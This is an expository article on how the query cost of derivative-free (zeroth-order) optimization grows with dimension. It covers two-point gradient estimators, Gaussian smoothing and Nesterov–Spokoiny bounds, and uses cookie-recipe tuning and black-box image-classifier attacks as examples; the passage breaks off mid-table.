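# How the query cost of zeroth-order optimization depends on dimension

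## What does a zeroth-order method do, and what do its bounds count?

Zeroth-order optimization minimizes a function using only its values, without its gradient, the vector of slopes that points in the direction of steepest increase. The method evaluates the function at a point, then uses the values collected so far to choose the next point. The field is also called derivative-free, gradient-free, black-box or simulation-based optimization, and it is about as old as electronic computing. According to *Derivative-Free Optimization Methods* (Larson, Menickelly and Wild, 2019), one of the earliest calculations on the MANIAC computer was a data-fitting problem with six unknowns, which Fermi and Metropolis solved this way in 1952.

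Zeroth-order methods are useful when gradients are unavailable because the function values come from a laboratory, a simulation or a service whose internal workings are hidden. Evaluating the function then usually takes most of the time or money. Known guarantees on the number of evaluations needed tend to grow with d, the number of variables, while comparable guarantees for methods that use gradients often do not depend on d.

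For example, *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert*, by Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues, describes how staff at Google tuned a recipe for chocolate chip cookies. The variables were the amounts of ingredients such as sugar, salt and butter, six at first and about a dozen later. To evaluate the function at one point, the team baked a recipe and collected taste scores. No one can write down the derivative of tastiness with respect to salt, so the software fitted a statistical model to the scores alone and used it to propose new recipes. The project took 144 evaluations.

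A black-box attack on an image classifier has the same form but far more variables. The attacker can submit any image and read the score the classifier gives each label, but cannot inspect the network. The attacker starts with a correctly labelled image and looks for a small change, within a perturbation budget τ, that alters the classifier's answer. The attacker can do this by minimizing the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels. The answer has changed once this difference falls below zero. The dimension d is the number of pixels times the number of colour channels (150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels), and each submitted image counts as one query.

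### Assumptions about the function

No method can guarantee anything about an arbitrary function, because the minimum could sit in a narrow hole that every query misses. Theorems therefore assume some regularity. In the definitions below, ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between x and y.

- A function is **convex** if its graph never rises above the straight chord between two of its points: f((1 − γ)x + γy) ≤ (1 − γ)f(x) + γf(y) for every γ between 0 and 1. Picture a bowl, perhaps with creases or a flat bottom.
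- It is **M-Lipschitz** if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ M‖x − y‖. Picture a hillside that is nowhere steeper than M but may have sharp ridges.
- It is **L-smooth** if its gradient changes by at most L‖x − y‖ between x and y. Picture a surface without creases, which bends no more sharply than a parabola of curvature L.
- It is **α-strongly convex** if, at every point, a parabola of curvature α touches the graph there and lies below it everywhere else. Picture a bowl that curves upwards in every direction and so has no flat bottom.

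Convexity matters because it lets us draw global conclusions from local information. Bubeck (2014) shows in *Convex Optimization* that any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. A neural network's score is generally not convex in the pixels, so theorems about convex functions apply to the image attack only by analogy.

Two more quantities complete the statement of a problem. The accuracy ε is the largest allowed gap between the value found and the minimum value. The radius R bounds the distance from the starting point to a minimizer. Without R there is no finite bound on the number of queries, because the solution could always be moved further away, as Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*.

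### What a method with gradients needs

Zeroth-order methods are usually compared with first-order methods, which receive the gradient at each point they visit. At a kink, where the gradient doesn't exist, a first-order method uses a subgradient, which is the slope of a plane that touches the graph there and never rises above it.

For a convex M-Lipschitz function, the basic method is subgradient descent, which moves from x to x − ηg, where g is a subgradient at x and η is the step size, and projects back onto the feasible set if the step leaves it. Each step reduces the squared distance to a minimizer by at least 2ηδ − η²M², where δ is the current error. Since the squared distance starts at no more than R² and cannot fall below zero, summing over k steps shows that the average error is at most R²/(2ηk) + ηM²/2. The step size η = R/(M√k) minimizes this bound, giving MR/√k, so **M²R²/ε²**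 steps are enough to bring the average error down to ε.

Smoothness helps because the gradient shrinks near the minimum, so the method can take larger steps without overshooting. Gradient descent with step size 1/L has an error of at most 2LR²/(k + 4) after k steps, so reaching error ε takes on the order of **LR²/ε** steps. Nesterov's accelerated method of 1983 computes each gradient at a point extrapolated from the last two iterates. Its error is at most 2LR²/(k + 1)², which reduces the number of steps to the order of **√(LR²/ε)**.

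With M, L and R all equal to 1 and ε = 0.01, these guarantees require 10,000 steps of subgradient descent, 196 steps of gradient descent or 14 accelerated steps. Strong convexity improves the dependence on accuracy further. Gradient descent then needs on the order of κ·log(1/ε) steps and accelerated methods on the order of √κ·log(1/ε), where κ = L/α is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature.

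None of these expressions contains d, but M, L and R may grow with it. For example, if every pixel of an image may change by 0.01, the furthest permitted image is 0.01√d from the original. Some other first-order methods have bounds that contain d explicitly. The centre-of-gravity method, which uses each subgradient to cut away part of the remaining region, needs about d·log(1/ε) queries. This is fewer than subgradient descent needs when ε is very small.

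### Queries, iterations and parallel rounds

An iteration is one update of the current point. A query is one evaluation of the function at one point. A parallel round is a batch of queries that can run at the same time because none depends on another's result. The three counts can differ enormously for the same run.

A method for smooth functions can imitate accelerated gradient descent by measuring each slope separately. At each step, it evaluates the function at the current point and again after a tiny move along each of the d axes, for a total of d + 1 queries. *Near-Optimal Deterministic Exact-Value Zeroth-Order Complexity for Smooth Convex Optimization* (2026) contains a guarantee of this form, with about 2√(LR²/ε) steps. For d = 10,000 and LR²/ε = 100, the method takes 20 steps and 200,020 queries. If 10,001 copies of the function ran in parallel, those queries would take only 20 rounds.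 The total number of queries still matters to someone who pays for each one, such as an attacker on a commercial service. The cookie team in Pittsburgh typically baked 12 recipes at a time, so the number of baking sessions mattered to them as well.

Comparing gradient calls with function values can therefore mislead. *Near-Optimal Exact-Value Zeroth-Order Complexity for Smooth Strongly Convex Optimization* (2026) includes an explicit warning that the familiar √κ·log(1/ε) bound leaves out the d evaluations needed to recover one gradient. Whether a gradient should count as one unit or as d is partly a matter of convention. If each coordinate of the gradient takes as much work to compute as one function value, the two kinds of method require the same work, as Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) note in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*. But when the function's source code is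 available, algorithmic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to the program line by line, computes the whole gradient with about as much work as a single function value. The factor of d is then real extra work, so Larson and colleagues advise considering such alternatives before turning to a derivative-free method.

Batching queries can reduce the number of sequential iterations without reducing the total number of queries. For Lipschitz functions, Gasnikov and colleagues describe a scheme that uses about d^(1/4)·MR/ε sequential iterations but dM²R²/ε² queries in total. With d = 10,000, M = R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 1,000 iterations and 100 million queries, ignoring constant factors.

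### From error rates to query counts

Some papers bound the error after k steps, and others bound the number of steps needed to reach a given error. The dimension factor differs between the two. Duchi and colleagues describe the convergence rate of their two-point method, which uses two function values per step, as worse than that of a gradient method by a factor of √d. This corresponds to a factor of d in the number of queries needed to reach a given error.

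If M = R = 1 and d = 10,000, then √d = 100. After k steps, the gradient method has an error of about 1/√k and the two-point method about 100/√k. To reach ε = 0.01, the gradient method needs √k = 100, or 10,000 steps. The two-point method needs √k = 10,000, or 100 million steps, which is 10,000 times as many. The ratio is this large because error falls only with the square root of the number of steps, so reducing it by a factor of 100 takes 100² times as many steps.

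For other rates the conversion is different. Leaving out constants and logarithms, three guarantees for two-point methods look quite unlike one another as error rates and yet contain the same factor of d as step counts:

| Function and method | Error after k gradient steps | Error after k two-point steps | Two-point steps to reach ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | MR/√k | √d · MR/√k | d · M²R²/ε² |
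| Smooth | LR²/k | d · LR²/k | d · LR²/ε |
| Smooth, accelerated | LR²/k² | d² · LR²/k² | d · √(LR²/ε) |

Each two-point step costs two queries, which doubles the last column and does not affect its dependence on d.

### Upper, lower and minimax bounds

An upper bound on the number of queries shows that a particular method reaches accuracy ε within that number on every function in a class. A lower bound shows that any method making fewer than a certain number of queries fails to reach that accuracy on at least one function in the class. Both usually ignore the computation between queries.

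Linear functions show how a lower bound works. Let f(x) = ⟨a, x⟩, where a is an unknown d-dimensional vector of length M and x must stay within distance R of the origin. The minimum is −MR, and a single gradient reveals a, which is enough to find the minimizer. Suppose a deterministic method queries fewer than d function values and receives the answer 0 every time. Some vector a of length M is perpendicular to all the points queried, and both a and −a fit every answer. Whatever point the method returns, at least one of these two functions is zero or more there, so the error for that function is at least MR. A deterministic method therefore needs at least d function values to guarantee an error below MR.

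This argument shows only that a method must make about d queries in total, not that it must make d queries for every step a gradient method takes. The query count in the table, d·M²R²/ε², is d times the number of gradient steps, and a lower bound containing that product is much harder to prove.

The minimax bound is the exact threshold that upper and lower bounds enclose. Duchi and colleagues define the minimax error after k observations as

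inf over methods A, sup over functions f, of E[f(x̂) − min f],

where x̂ is the point that A returns and E is the average over all randomness. One first fixes a method and finds its expected error on the function that suits it worst, then chooses the method for which this figure is smallest. If an upper and a lower bound agree up to a constant, they determine the minimax cost up to that constant.

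A minimax bound describes the hardest function in a class, so a particular classifier may be far easier to attack. The bound is also specific to the function class, the type of query and the type of guarantee. For example, a guarantee on the average error is not equivalent to one that holds with 99% probability.

### Exact, paired and independently noisy values

The type of query needs the most care, because "a function value" can mean three things.

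With *exact values*, a query returns the true value f(x) of one fixed function. An example, apart from rounding, is a trained classifier that always gives the same scores for the same image.

With *paired values*, the function is an average over a random sample ξ, f(x) = E[F(x; ξ)], and the method receives F(x; ξ) and F(y; ξ) at two points x and y for the same ξ. This happens when someone tests two settings of a model on the same random batch of data, or runs a simulation at two settings with the same random seed.

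With *independent noise*, every value carries its own fresh error, as in most physical measurements.

Pairing two evaluations, so that the same error enters both, helps a lot when the points are close together. Suppose a function has slope 1 and a method compares two points 0.001 apart, so the true values differ by 0.001. If each value carries an independent error of typical size 0.1, the error in the difference is about 0.14, or 140 times the true difference. It would take about 20,000 repetitions just to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. With pairing, the error cancels and the difference is right. The cookie team used a rough version of pairing in Pittsburgh, where each taster first ate a control cookie and scored the others relative to it, which removed influences such as the weather. In the larger Californian trial, Kochanski and colleagues could not use a control and relied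 on averaging, with a median of about 56 ratings per recipe.

Lower bounds for noisy values do not automatically carry over to exact ones. The usual proofs show that noise makes two functions statistically hard to tell apart, but exact values are fully determined by the function and the method's own random choices. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a different kind of proof to obtain the factor of d for exact values and Lipschitz functions. Before that paper, the best lower bound for randomized methods in this setting was no higher than the one for gradients.

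The table below gives orders of magnitude for convex Lipschitz functions with M = R = 1 and d = 10,000, omitting constants and logarithms. The last row assumes noise of variance 1.

| What a query returns | Order of the query count | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact subgradient | min{d, 1/ε²} | 100 | 10,000 |
| Exact value | d · min{d, 1/ε²} | 1 million | 100 million |
| One of two paired values | d/ε² | 1 million | 10 billion |
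| Value with independent noise | at least d²/ε² | 10 billion | 100 trillion |

At low accuracy, a method needs about as many queries with exact values as with paired values. At high accuracy, the number of queries with exact values stops growing, apart from logarithmic factors, because the method has enough queries to map the function in detail. With paired values the number keeps growing, because the method must still average out the randomness of the samples. Independent noise increases the number of queries by a further factor of at least d in the worst case.

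## Why does a gradient estimated from two values cost a factor of d?

A two-point method moves along a random direction by an amount proportional to the slope it measures there. On average these moves follow the gradient, but each is typically about √d times as long as the gradient and almost perpendicular to it. To keep the perpendicular movement from undoing its progress, the method must scale its steps down by a factor of about d, so it needs about d times as many.

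### Gaussian smoothing

The standard analysis starts from a blurred copy of the function. Let u be a Gaussian vector, meaning that its d coordinates are independent draws from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let μ be the smoothing radius. Gaussian smoothing replaces f by

f_μ(x) = E f(x + μu),

the average of f over a cloud of random points around x. Since ‖u‖² is d on average, a typical point in the cloud lies about μ√d from x.

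The gradient of f_μ can be written in terms of function values alone. Substituting y = x + μu turns the average into an integral,

f_μ(x) = C ∫ f(y) exp(−‖y − x‖²/(2μ²)) dy,

where C does not depend on x. Now x appears only inside the exponential, so there is no need to differentiate f. The gradient of the exponential with respect to x is the exponential times (y − x)/μ², which equals u/μ. Therefore

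∇f_μ(x) = E[f(x + μu)u/μ] = E[(f(x + μu) − f(x))u/μ].

The second equality holds because u averages to zero, so subtracting f(x)u/μ leaves the mean unchanged. The vector in the last bracket is the two-point estimator. It takes two queries and is unbiased for the gradient of f_μ: its average is exactly ∇f_μ(x), however large μ is. The method therefore minimizes f_μ instead of f, and Gasnikov and colleagues stress that it is no longer approximating the gradient of f.

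Subtracting f(x) can make the estimate much smaller. Suppose f(x) = 1, d = 10,000 and μ = 0.001. Without the subtraction, the estimate includes the vector f(x)u/μ, which has a length of about 100,000 and contains no information about the slope. Nesterov (2011) points out in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* that an earlier analysis of smoothing used the one-value form, whereas the difference stays bounded as μ shrinks. This is why the newer guarantees are better.

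Minimizing f_μ instead of f introduces an error, which the assumptions on f keep under control:

- If f is M-Lipschitz, then |f_μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ μM·E‖u‖ ≤ **μM√d**.
- If f is L-smooth, the linear part of the change in f averages to zero and only the curvature remains, so |f_μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ E[Lμ²‖u‖²/2] = **μ²Ld/2**.

Neither bound can be improved much. The function M‖x‖ nearly attains the first at its minimum, and ½L‖x‖² attains the second everywhere. With d = 10,000 and M = L = 1, μ must be at most 0.00005 in the Lipschitz case and 0.001 in the smooth case to keep the smoothing error within 0.005.

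For a smooth function, ∇f_μ(x) is also the average of ∇f(x + μu), so it differs from ∇f(x) by at most Lμ√d. Nesterov's bound on this difference, μL(d + 3)^(3/2)/2, is much looser in high dimension. For d = 10,000, L = 1 and μ = 0.001, it is about 500, while Lμ√d is 0.1.

A Gaussian vector can be arbitrarily long, so the function must be defined everywhere. An image classifier, however, accepts only a limited range of pixel values, and directions of fixed length are easier to keep within that range.

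### The length of the estimate

With exact values, μ can be as small as rounding allows. As it goes to zero, the estimate becomes

⟨g, u⟩u, where g = ∇f(x).

The estimate is the random direction u multiplied by the slope along u. Its average is the gradient g, because the coordinates of u are uncorrelated and have variance 1.

Its squared length is ⟨g, u⟩²‖u‖². The Gaussian distribution looks the same from every angle, so we can choose axes that put g along the first one. Then ⟨g, u⟩ = ‖g‖u₁, and

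E‖⟨g, u⟩u‖² = ‖g‖² · E[u₁²(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²)] = ‖g‖² · (3 + d − 1) = **(d + 2)‖g‖²**.

The 3 is the average fourth power of a standard normal variable, and each of the other d − 1 products averages 1. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) give this exact value in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*. Nesterov's proof uses the slightly larger factor d + 4, which does not change the order of the bounds.

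The part of the estimate along g contributes 3‖g‖² to the expected squared length, whatever the dimension, and the part perpendicular to g contributes the other (d − 1)‖g‖². For d = 10,000, the estimate is typically about 100 times as long as the gradient and makes an angle of more than 89 degrees with it. The estimate never points against the gradient, because its inner product with g is ⟨g, u⟩², which cannot be negative.

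The calculation is shorter if u is drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius √d. Then ‖u‖² is always d, so the estimate's mean squared length is d·E⟨g, u⟩² = **d‖g‖²**. Duchi and colleagues use this argument for their smooth guarantee. The argument applies to any u with fixed length and uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Ma and Huang, 2025) lists two other such choices, a vector of random plus and minus ones and a single randomly chosen coordinate axis scaled by √d. Gaussian directions give a slightly larger value because their length varies.

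Ma and Huang state a theorem that no distribution of directions can bring the factor below d while the estimate remains unbiased, but the theorem is too strong as written. For example, when d = 2 and g = (1, 0), we can choose the first axis with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.01. Scaling each direction by one over the square root of its probability keeps the estimate unbiased, and the estimate's mean squared length is then 1/0.99, or about 1.01, instead of 2.

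This trick requires knowing roughly where g points. If the distribution of u is chosen without that knowledge, the estimate's squared length, averaged over u and all directions of a unit vector g, is E‖u‖⁴/d. This is at least (E‖u‖²)²/d = d, so the factor is d or more for at least some gradients.

Ma and Huang also propose directions for which ⟨g, u⟩ always has the same size, ‖g‖. The resulting gradient estimates also have a mean squared length of d‖g‖², but their errors are smaller along the coordinates where the gradient is large. The method must estimate g before it can construct these directions. It converged faster than existing zeroth-order approaches in a test on fine-tuning a language model with 1.3 billion parameters.

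### Why the step must be shorter

Suppose f is L-smooth and the method moves from x to x − ηv. The value of f then changes by at most

−η⟨g, v⟩ + Lη²‖v‖²/2.

The first term is the change predicted by the slope, and the second is the most that curvature can add to it. If v is the true gradient g, the bound is −η‖g‖² + Lη²‖g‖²/2. It is lowest at η = 1/L, where it guarantees a decrease of ‖g‖²/(2L).

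If v is the Gaussian estimate, the expected progress term is the same as for the true gradient, because the estimate is correct on average. The curvature term is d + 2 times as large, because it depends on the estimate's squared length. The best step size is therefore 1/(L(d + 2)), and the guaranteed expected decrease is ‖g‖²/(2L(d + 2)), both smaller than for the true gradient by a factor of d + 2. Doubling this step size reduces the guaranteed decrease to zero.

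The step size is about d times smaller than in gradient descent, but the estimate is about √d times longer than the gradient, so each step typically moves the point about 1/√d as far as a gradient step would. Only about 1/√d of that movement is along the gradient, so each step makes about 1/d as much progress.

### The quadratic ½‖x‖²

For f(x) = ½‖x‖² everything can be worked out exactly. The gradient at x is x itself, the minimizer is 0, and gradient descent with step size 1 reaches it in a single step. The two-point method moves to

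x⁺ = x − η⟨x, u⟩u.

Expanding the square gives

‖x⁺‖² = ‖x‖² − 2η⟨x, u⟩² + η²⟨x, u⟩²‖u‖².

The average of ⟨x, u⟩² is ‖x‖², and the average of ⟨x, u⟩²‖u‖² is (d + 2)‖x‖², so

E‖x⁺‖² = (1 − 2η + (d + 2)η²)‖x‖².

The bracket is smallest at η = 1/(d + 2), where it equals 1 − 1/(d + 2). The directions at different steps are independent, so after k steps the expected squared distance from the minimizer and the expected value of f are both multiplied by (1 − 1/(d + 2))^k.

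For d = 1,000, reducing f by a factor of 100 takes ln(100) × 1,002 steps, or about 4,600, and twice as many queries. After 4,600 steps, the value of f typically differs by only about 10% from one run to another. Using gradient descent's step size of 1 would instead multiply the expected squared distance to the minimum by 1,001 at every step.

A better rule for choosing the step size would hardly help, because each step gives information about only one direction out of d. Once u is drawn, the best possible step along it removes the whole component of x in that direction. This component accounts for 1/d of ‖x‖² on average, so even a perfect step size multiplies the expected value of ‖x‖² by 1 − 1/d. Drawing u from the sphere and using the fixed step size 1/d gives exactly this factor.

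These figures apply when μ is practically zero. With a positive μ, the estimator (f(x + μu) − f(x))u/μ equals (⟨x, u⟩ + μ‖u‖²/2)u on this function. The extra term adds about μ²d³/4 to the estimator's mean squared length. This matters little far from the minimum, but the method stops improving once ‖x‖ is about μd/2, which is 0.05 for d = 1,000 and μ = 0.0001. In the symmetric estimator (f(x + μu) − f(x − μu))u/(2μ), the curvature terms cancel, leaving exactly ⟨x, u⟩u. For smooth functions in general, the cancellation is only partial. Nesterov's bound on the squared length contains an extra term of μ²L²(d + 6)³/2 for the one-sided estimator and a quarter of that for the symmetric one.

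### Several directions at once

A method can also measure the slope along m random directions before each step. This takes m + 1 queries, since all the differences can reuse f(x).

The quality of the estimate v depends on θ, the angle between v and g. If the method moves the best distance along −v, the bound for smooth functions guarantees a decrease of cos²(θ)·‖g‖²/(2L). A full gradient step guarantees ‖g‖²/(2L), so cos²(θ) is the fraction of that guaranteed decrease achieved by using v.

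The most accurate way to combine the slopes is to project g onto the span of the m directions. The m slopes determine this projection. Its squared cosine with g is the fraction of ‖g‖² that lies in the span. Since the span is equally likely to have any orientation, the expected fraction is the same for every g. Over d perpendicular unit vectors, the fractions add up to m, the dimension of the span, so each is **m/d** on average.

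The simpler way is to average the m separate estimates ⟨g, uᵢ⟩uᵢ. The expected squared length of this average is a sum over pairs of estimates, divided by m². Each of the m pairs of an estimate with itself contributes (d + 2)‖g‖² to the sum, and each of the m(m − 1) pairs of different estimates contributes ‖g‖², so the result is ‖g‖²(m + d + 1)/m. By the argument used for a single direction, the best fixed step then makes **m/(m + d + 1)** times as much progress as a gradient step. This fraction is also approximately the expected squared cosine of the angle between the averaged estimate and g.

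For d = 1,000 the two methods compare as follows:

| Directions m | Queries | Share with projection | Share with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 11 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 101 | 10% | 9% |
| 500 | 501 | 50% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 100% | 50% |

While m is much smaller than d, using ten times as many directions gives about ten times as much progress per step. The number of steps falls, but the total number of queries stays about the same, except that sharing f(x) across directions saves up to half of them. Duchi and colleagues find the same pattern in their convergence rate, where averaging m directions replaces the factor √d with √(1 + d/m).

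Once m is comparable to d, averaging wastes queries because independent random directions overlap, so some queries measure what earlier ones already have. Reaching a share of 90% would take about 9,000 directions. Projection avoids this but requires solving a system of m linear equations or first making the directions perpendicular. If they are perpendicular and of equal length, averaging gives the projection up to a scale factor.

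### Random directions or coordinate differences?

The coordinate axes are already perpendicular, so measuring the slope along all d of them is the case m = d of projection. It estimates the whole gradient from d + 1 values. For an L-smooth function, each slope is wrong by at most Lμ/2, which gives a deterministic bound of Lμ√d/2 on the error of the whole vector. Larson and colleagues treat this method as the baseline, arguing that derivative-free methods should be designed to outperform gradient methods that use numerical differences.

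Single random directions don't clearly pass that test. On the quadratic with d = 1,000, coordinate differences land almost exactly on the minimizer after one step and 1,001 queries, whereas the two-point method needs about 9,200 queries to reduce f by a factor of 100. This example favors coordinate differences because the curvature is the same in every direction, so one gradient step solves it. The gap is smaller in the general bounds for smooth functions. To guarantee the decrease of one full gradient step, the two-point method needs about d + 2 steps, or 2(d + 2) queries, which is roughly twice the d + 1 queries that coordinate differences need.

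Berahas and colleagues compare the methods by how many function values they need to bring the estimate's error below a fixed fraction of the gradient's length. This standard is stricter, and meeting it is enough for ordinary descent methods to converge. Averaging m Gaussian directions leaves a mean squared error of (d + 1)‖g‖²/m. For a typical error of half the gradient's length, m must be 4(d + 1), or about 4,000 directions when d = 1,000. Even then, the error is small enough only with some probability at each step, whereas coordinate differences meet the standard with certainty if μ is small enough. A method that uses fewer random directions can still converge, but Berahas and colleagues note that its steps must be about d times smaller.

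This standard somewhat understates how well random directions work. In the quadratic example, the error of each estimate is typically more than 30 times the length of the gradient, but the method still converges because the errors largely cancel over many short steps. Total queries are a fairer measure, and in the smooth bounds above, the totals for the two approaches differ by a constant factor.

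Three years after co-authoring that comparison, Scheinberg (2022) argued in *Finite Difference Gradient Approximation* that random directions have no established advantage inside an optimization method, and that theory and experiments suggest they are at a disadvantage, at least for general problems. Scheinberg left open whether random directions are clearly better in some particular setting.

Random directions may be better than coordinate differences in some cases. Berahas and colleagues tested reinforcement-learning tasks on which coordinate differences did worse. Another possible case is a budget too small for even one full gradient, such as 10,000 queries for an image with 150,528 input values. Measuring m random coordinates captures the same share of the squared gradient on average, m/d, as projecting onto m random directions, but the share can vary much more. Suppose that d = 1,000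 and the gradient has only one nonzero coordinate. A random set of 100 coordinates contains it with probability 10% and otherwise finds no slope. Projection onto 100 Gaussian directions nearly always captures between 6% and 14% of the squared gradient, so the method makes some progress at almost every step.

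## How many queries do Nesterov and Spokoiny's methods need?

For smooth convex functions, Nesterov and Spokoiny's basic method needs on the order of d·LR²/ε queries, and their accelerated method needs on the order of d·√(LR²/ε). Both counts are about d times the number of steps the corresponding gradient method takes. Nesterov published these results alone in the 2011 preprint, and Spokoiny became a co-author of the 2017 journal version.

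### What came before

Random search is much older than these guarantees. Matyas's method of 1965 draws a Gaussian random point near the current one and moves there if the value is lower. Rastrigin studied fixed-length steps in random directions on quadratic functions, also keeping only those that lowered the value. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz procedure of 1952 estimates slopes from differences of noisy values. Polyak describes the two-point method in a textbook and states that it converges as μ goes to zero, but Nesterov points out that the book gives no explicit rule for choosing the parameters and no rate of convergence.

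Almost no bounds published before 2011 showed how the number of queries depends on d, though Gasnikov and colleagues slightly overstate this by writing that none existed. Stich, Müller and Gärtner prove in *Optimization of Convex Functions with Random Pursuit* (2011) that minimizing a function along one random direction after another takes about d times as many steps as gradient descent. They credit Karmanov with an earlier, very similar analysis of the same method, which the optimization community had overlooked.

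There was also little demand for such bounds. Algorithmic differentiation made gradients fast to compute in the early 1980s, so derivative-free methods went out of fashion for decades. Nesterov gives practical reasons for returning to them. Some models exist only as old software that is too expensive to modify, and algorithmic differentiation has to store every intermediate result, which may not fit in memory.

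### The basic method

Each step draws a Gaussian vector u and moves from x to

x⁺ = x − h·(f(x + μu) − f(x))u/μ.

For an L-smooth convex function, Nesterov chooses

h = 1/(4(d + 4)L) and μ ≤ 5/(3(d + 4)) · √(ε/(2L)).

The step size is 4(d + 4) times smaller than gradient descent's 1/L. With this step size, the expected error, averaged over the first N points, is at most

**4(d + 4)LR²/N + 9μ²(d + 4)²L/25.**

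The limit on μ keeps the second term below ε/2, and the first term falls to ε/2 after 8(d + 4)LR²/ε steps. The best point visited is at least as good as the average. The method can identify this point because it queries f at every point it visits.

### Where d enters the proof

The proof tracks the squared distance to a minimizer x*, as in the analysis of subgradient descent. Let v be the two-point estimate, g the gradient at x, and δ = f(x) − f(x*) the current error. Expanding the square gives

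‖x⁺ − x*‖² = ‖x − x*‖² − 2h⟨v, x − x*⟩ + h²‖v‖².

Three facts control the right-hand side on average:

1. The mean of v is ∇f_μ(x), and f_μ is convex, so the mean of ⟨v, x − x*⟩ is at least f_μ(x) − f_μ(x*). For a convex function, f_μ lies above f by at most μ²Ld/2. The mean is therefore at least δ − μ²Ld/2.
2. The mean of ‖v‖² is at most **2(d + 4)‖g‖²** + μ²L²(d + 6)³/2. This is the line at which the factor of d enters.
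3. The squared gradient satisfies ‖g‖² ≤ 2Lδ. A full gradient step lowers f by at least ‖g‖²/(2L), and no step can lower it by more than δ.

Together they give

E‖x⁺ − x*‖² ≤ ‖x − x*‖² − 2hδ + 4h²(d + 4)Lδ + (terms in μ²).

With the chosen h, the last term in δ equals hδ. The length of the estimate therefore cancels half of the progress, leaving the expected squared distance to fall by hδ. As with subgradient descent, summing over N steps bounds the sum of the expected errors by R²/h = 4(d + 4)LR², apart from the terms in μ². Dividing by N gives the theorem.

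If v were the true gradient, the second fact would be ‖v‖² = ‖g‖². The same argument would then allow h = 1/(2L) and bound the average error by 2LR²/N. The two-point bound is 2(d + 4) times as large. The factor of 2 comes from a loose inequality that separates the slope from the curvature. When μ is practically zero, the curvature part is negligible and the exact factor is d + 2, so the same proof gives 2(d + 2)LR²/N.

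### Acceleration

The accelerated method maintains two points, x and z. At each step it takes a weighted average y of the two, makes one two-point estimate at y, and uses it twice. A short step of size 1/(4(d + 4)L) from y gives the new x. A longer step, of size θ/a, updates z, where a is a weight that shrinks as the run proceeds and

θ = 1/(16(d + 4)²L).

(The preprint prints (d + 1)² in this definition, but its proof needs (d + 4)².)

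The proof works only if the decrease in f at x offsets the squared length of the long step in z. Apart from terms in μ², the expected decrease is at least θ/2 times the estimate's mean squared length. With true gradients and a step of 1/L, the decrease would be at least 1/(2L) times the gradient's squared length. θ contains two factors of about 1/d, one because the short step is about d times smaller and one because the estimate's squared length is about d times the gradient's. The bound is therefore like that of accelerated gradient descent on a function whose smoothness constant is 16(d + 4)²L instead of L. Replacing L in the usual rate LR²/k² gives an error of order **d²·LR²/k²**.

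Setting the error bound d²LR²/k² equal to ε gives k = d·√(LR²/ε), which has a single factor of d. About d two-point steps make as much progress as one gradient step, so k two-point steps make about as much progress as k/d gradient steps. Replacing k by k/d in LR²/k² gives the factor of d² in the bound.

Gasnikov and colleagues warn that readers easily mistake the rate for d/k², which would mean only √d·√(LR²/ε) steps. For d = 1,000 and LR²/ε = 100, that would be 316 steps instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. Those 316 steps would use 632 function values, too few to measure even one gradient by coordinate differences.

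The accelerated method needs about d times as many steps as its gradient counterpart to reach the same error. Lower bounds from 2026 show that no method can avoid this factor of d over a wide range of accuracies. Stich and colleagues describe the accelerated method as d² times slower, but that factor applies to the error, which is about d² times as large after the same number of steps.

### Strongly convex functions

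If f is also α-strongly convex, then δ is at least α/2 times the squared distance to the minimizer. The decrease of hδ in the proof above then becomes a decrease by a fixed fraction. Writing κ = L/α, each basic step multiplies the expected squared distance by at most

1 − 1/(8(d + 4)κ),

apart from a term in μ². The accelerated method's error bound shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/(4(d + 4)√κ) per step. The two methods therefore need on the order of **dκ·log(LR²/ε)** and **d√κ·log(LR²/ε)** steps.

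For d = 1,000 and κ = 100, reducing the bound by a factor of 100 takes about 3.7 million steps with the basic method or 185,000 with the accelerated one.

### A comparison with numbers

The table compares the guarantees for LR²/ε = 100 and d = 1,000. The accelerated two-point method has a free starting parameter, set to L here. Both two-point rows allow half of the error for smoothing. The last row shows the accelerated method from the first section, which measures every slope separately before each step.

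| Method | Steps | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 196 | 196 gradients |
| Accelerated gradient descent | 14 | 14 gradients |
| Basic two-point method | 803,200 | 1,606,400 values |
| Accelerated two-point method | 105,558 | 211,116 values |
| Accelerated, coordinate differences | 20 | 20,020 values |

The basic two-point method needs about 4,100 times as many steps as gradient descent, and the accelerated one needs about 7,500 times as many as its gradient-based counterpart. Both ratios are well above d = 1,000 because the order-of-magnitude bounds omit constants between 4 and 8. Much of the excess comes from looseness in the proof. With μ practically zero and the exact factor d + 2, the basic method's guarantee falls to 200,400 steps, about 1,000 times gradient descent's figure.

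Coordinate differences have the best guarantee of the three zeroth-order methods. In *Randomized gradient-free methods in convex optimization*, Gasnikov, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2022) describe this approach as optimal, up to constants, in the numbers of both queries and sequential steps.

Nesterov also tested the methods on a quadratic function known to be hard for gradient methods. To reach a relative accuracy of 0.000015, gradient descent took 7,654 steps and the basic random method took about 31,055 blocks of d steps each, averaged over 20 runs. The accelerated versions took 233 steps and about 953 blocks. Both random methods needed about 4d times as many steps as their counterparts. Nesterov's likely explanation is the step size, which is 4(d + 4) times smaller than gradient descent's and was kept because no theory justified a longer one. For vanishing μ, the calculation in the previous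 section supports a step about four times as long, which would probably remove most of the extra factor of 4.

### Functions with kinks

For convex M-Lipschitz functions, Nesterov proves two guarantees that differ by a factor of about 4d.

| What the method observes | Step size | Steps to reach ε |
|---|---|---|
| Exact slope along u | R/(M√((d + 4)N)) | (d + 4)M²R²/ε² |
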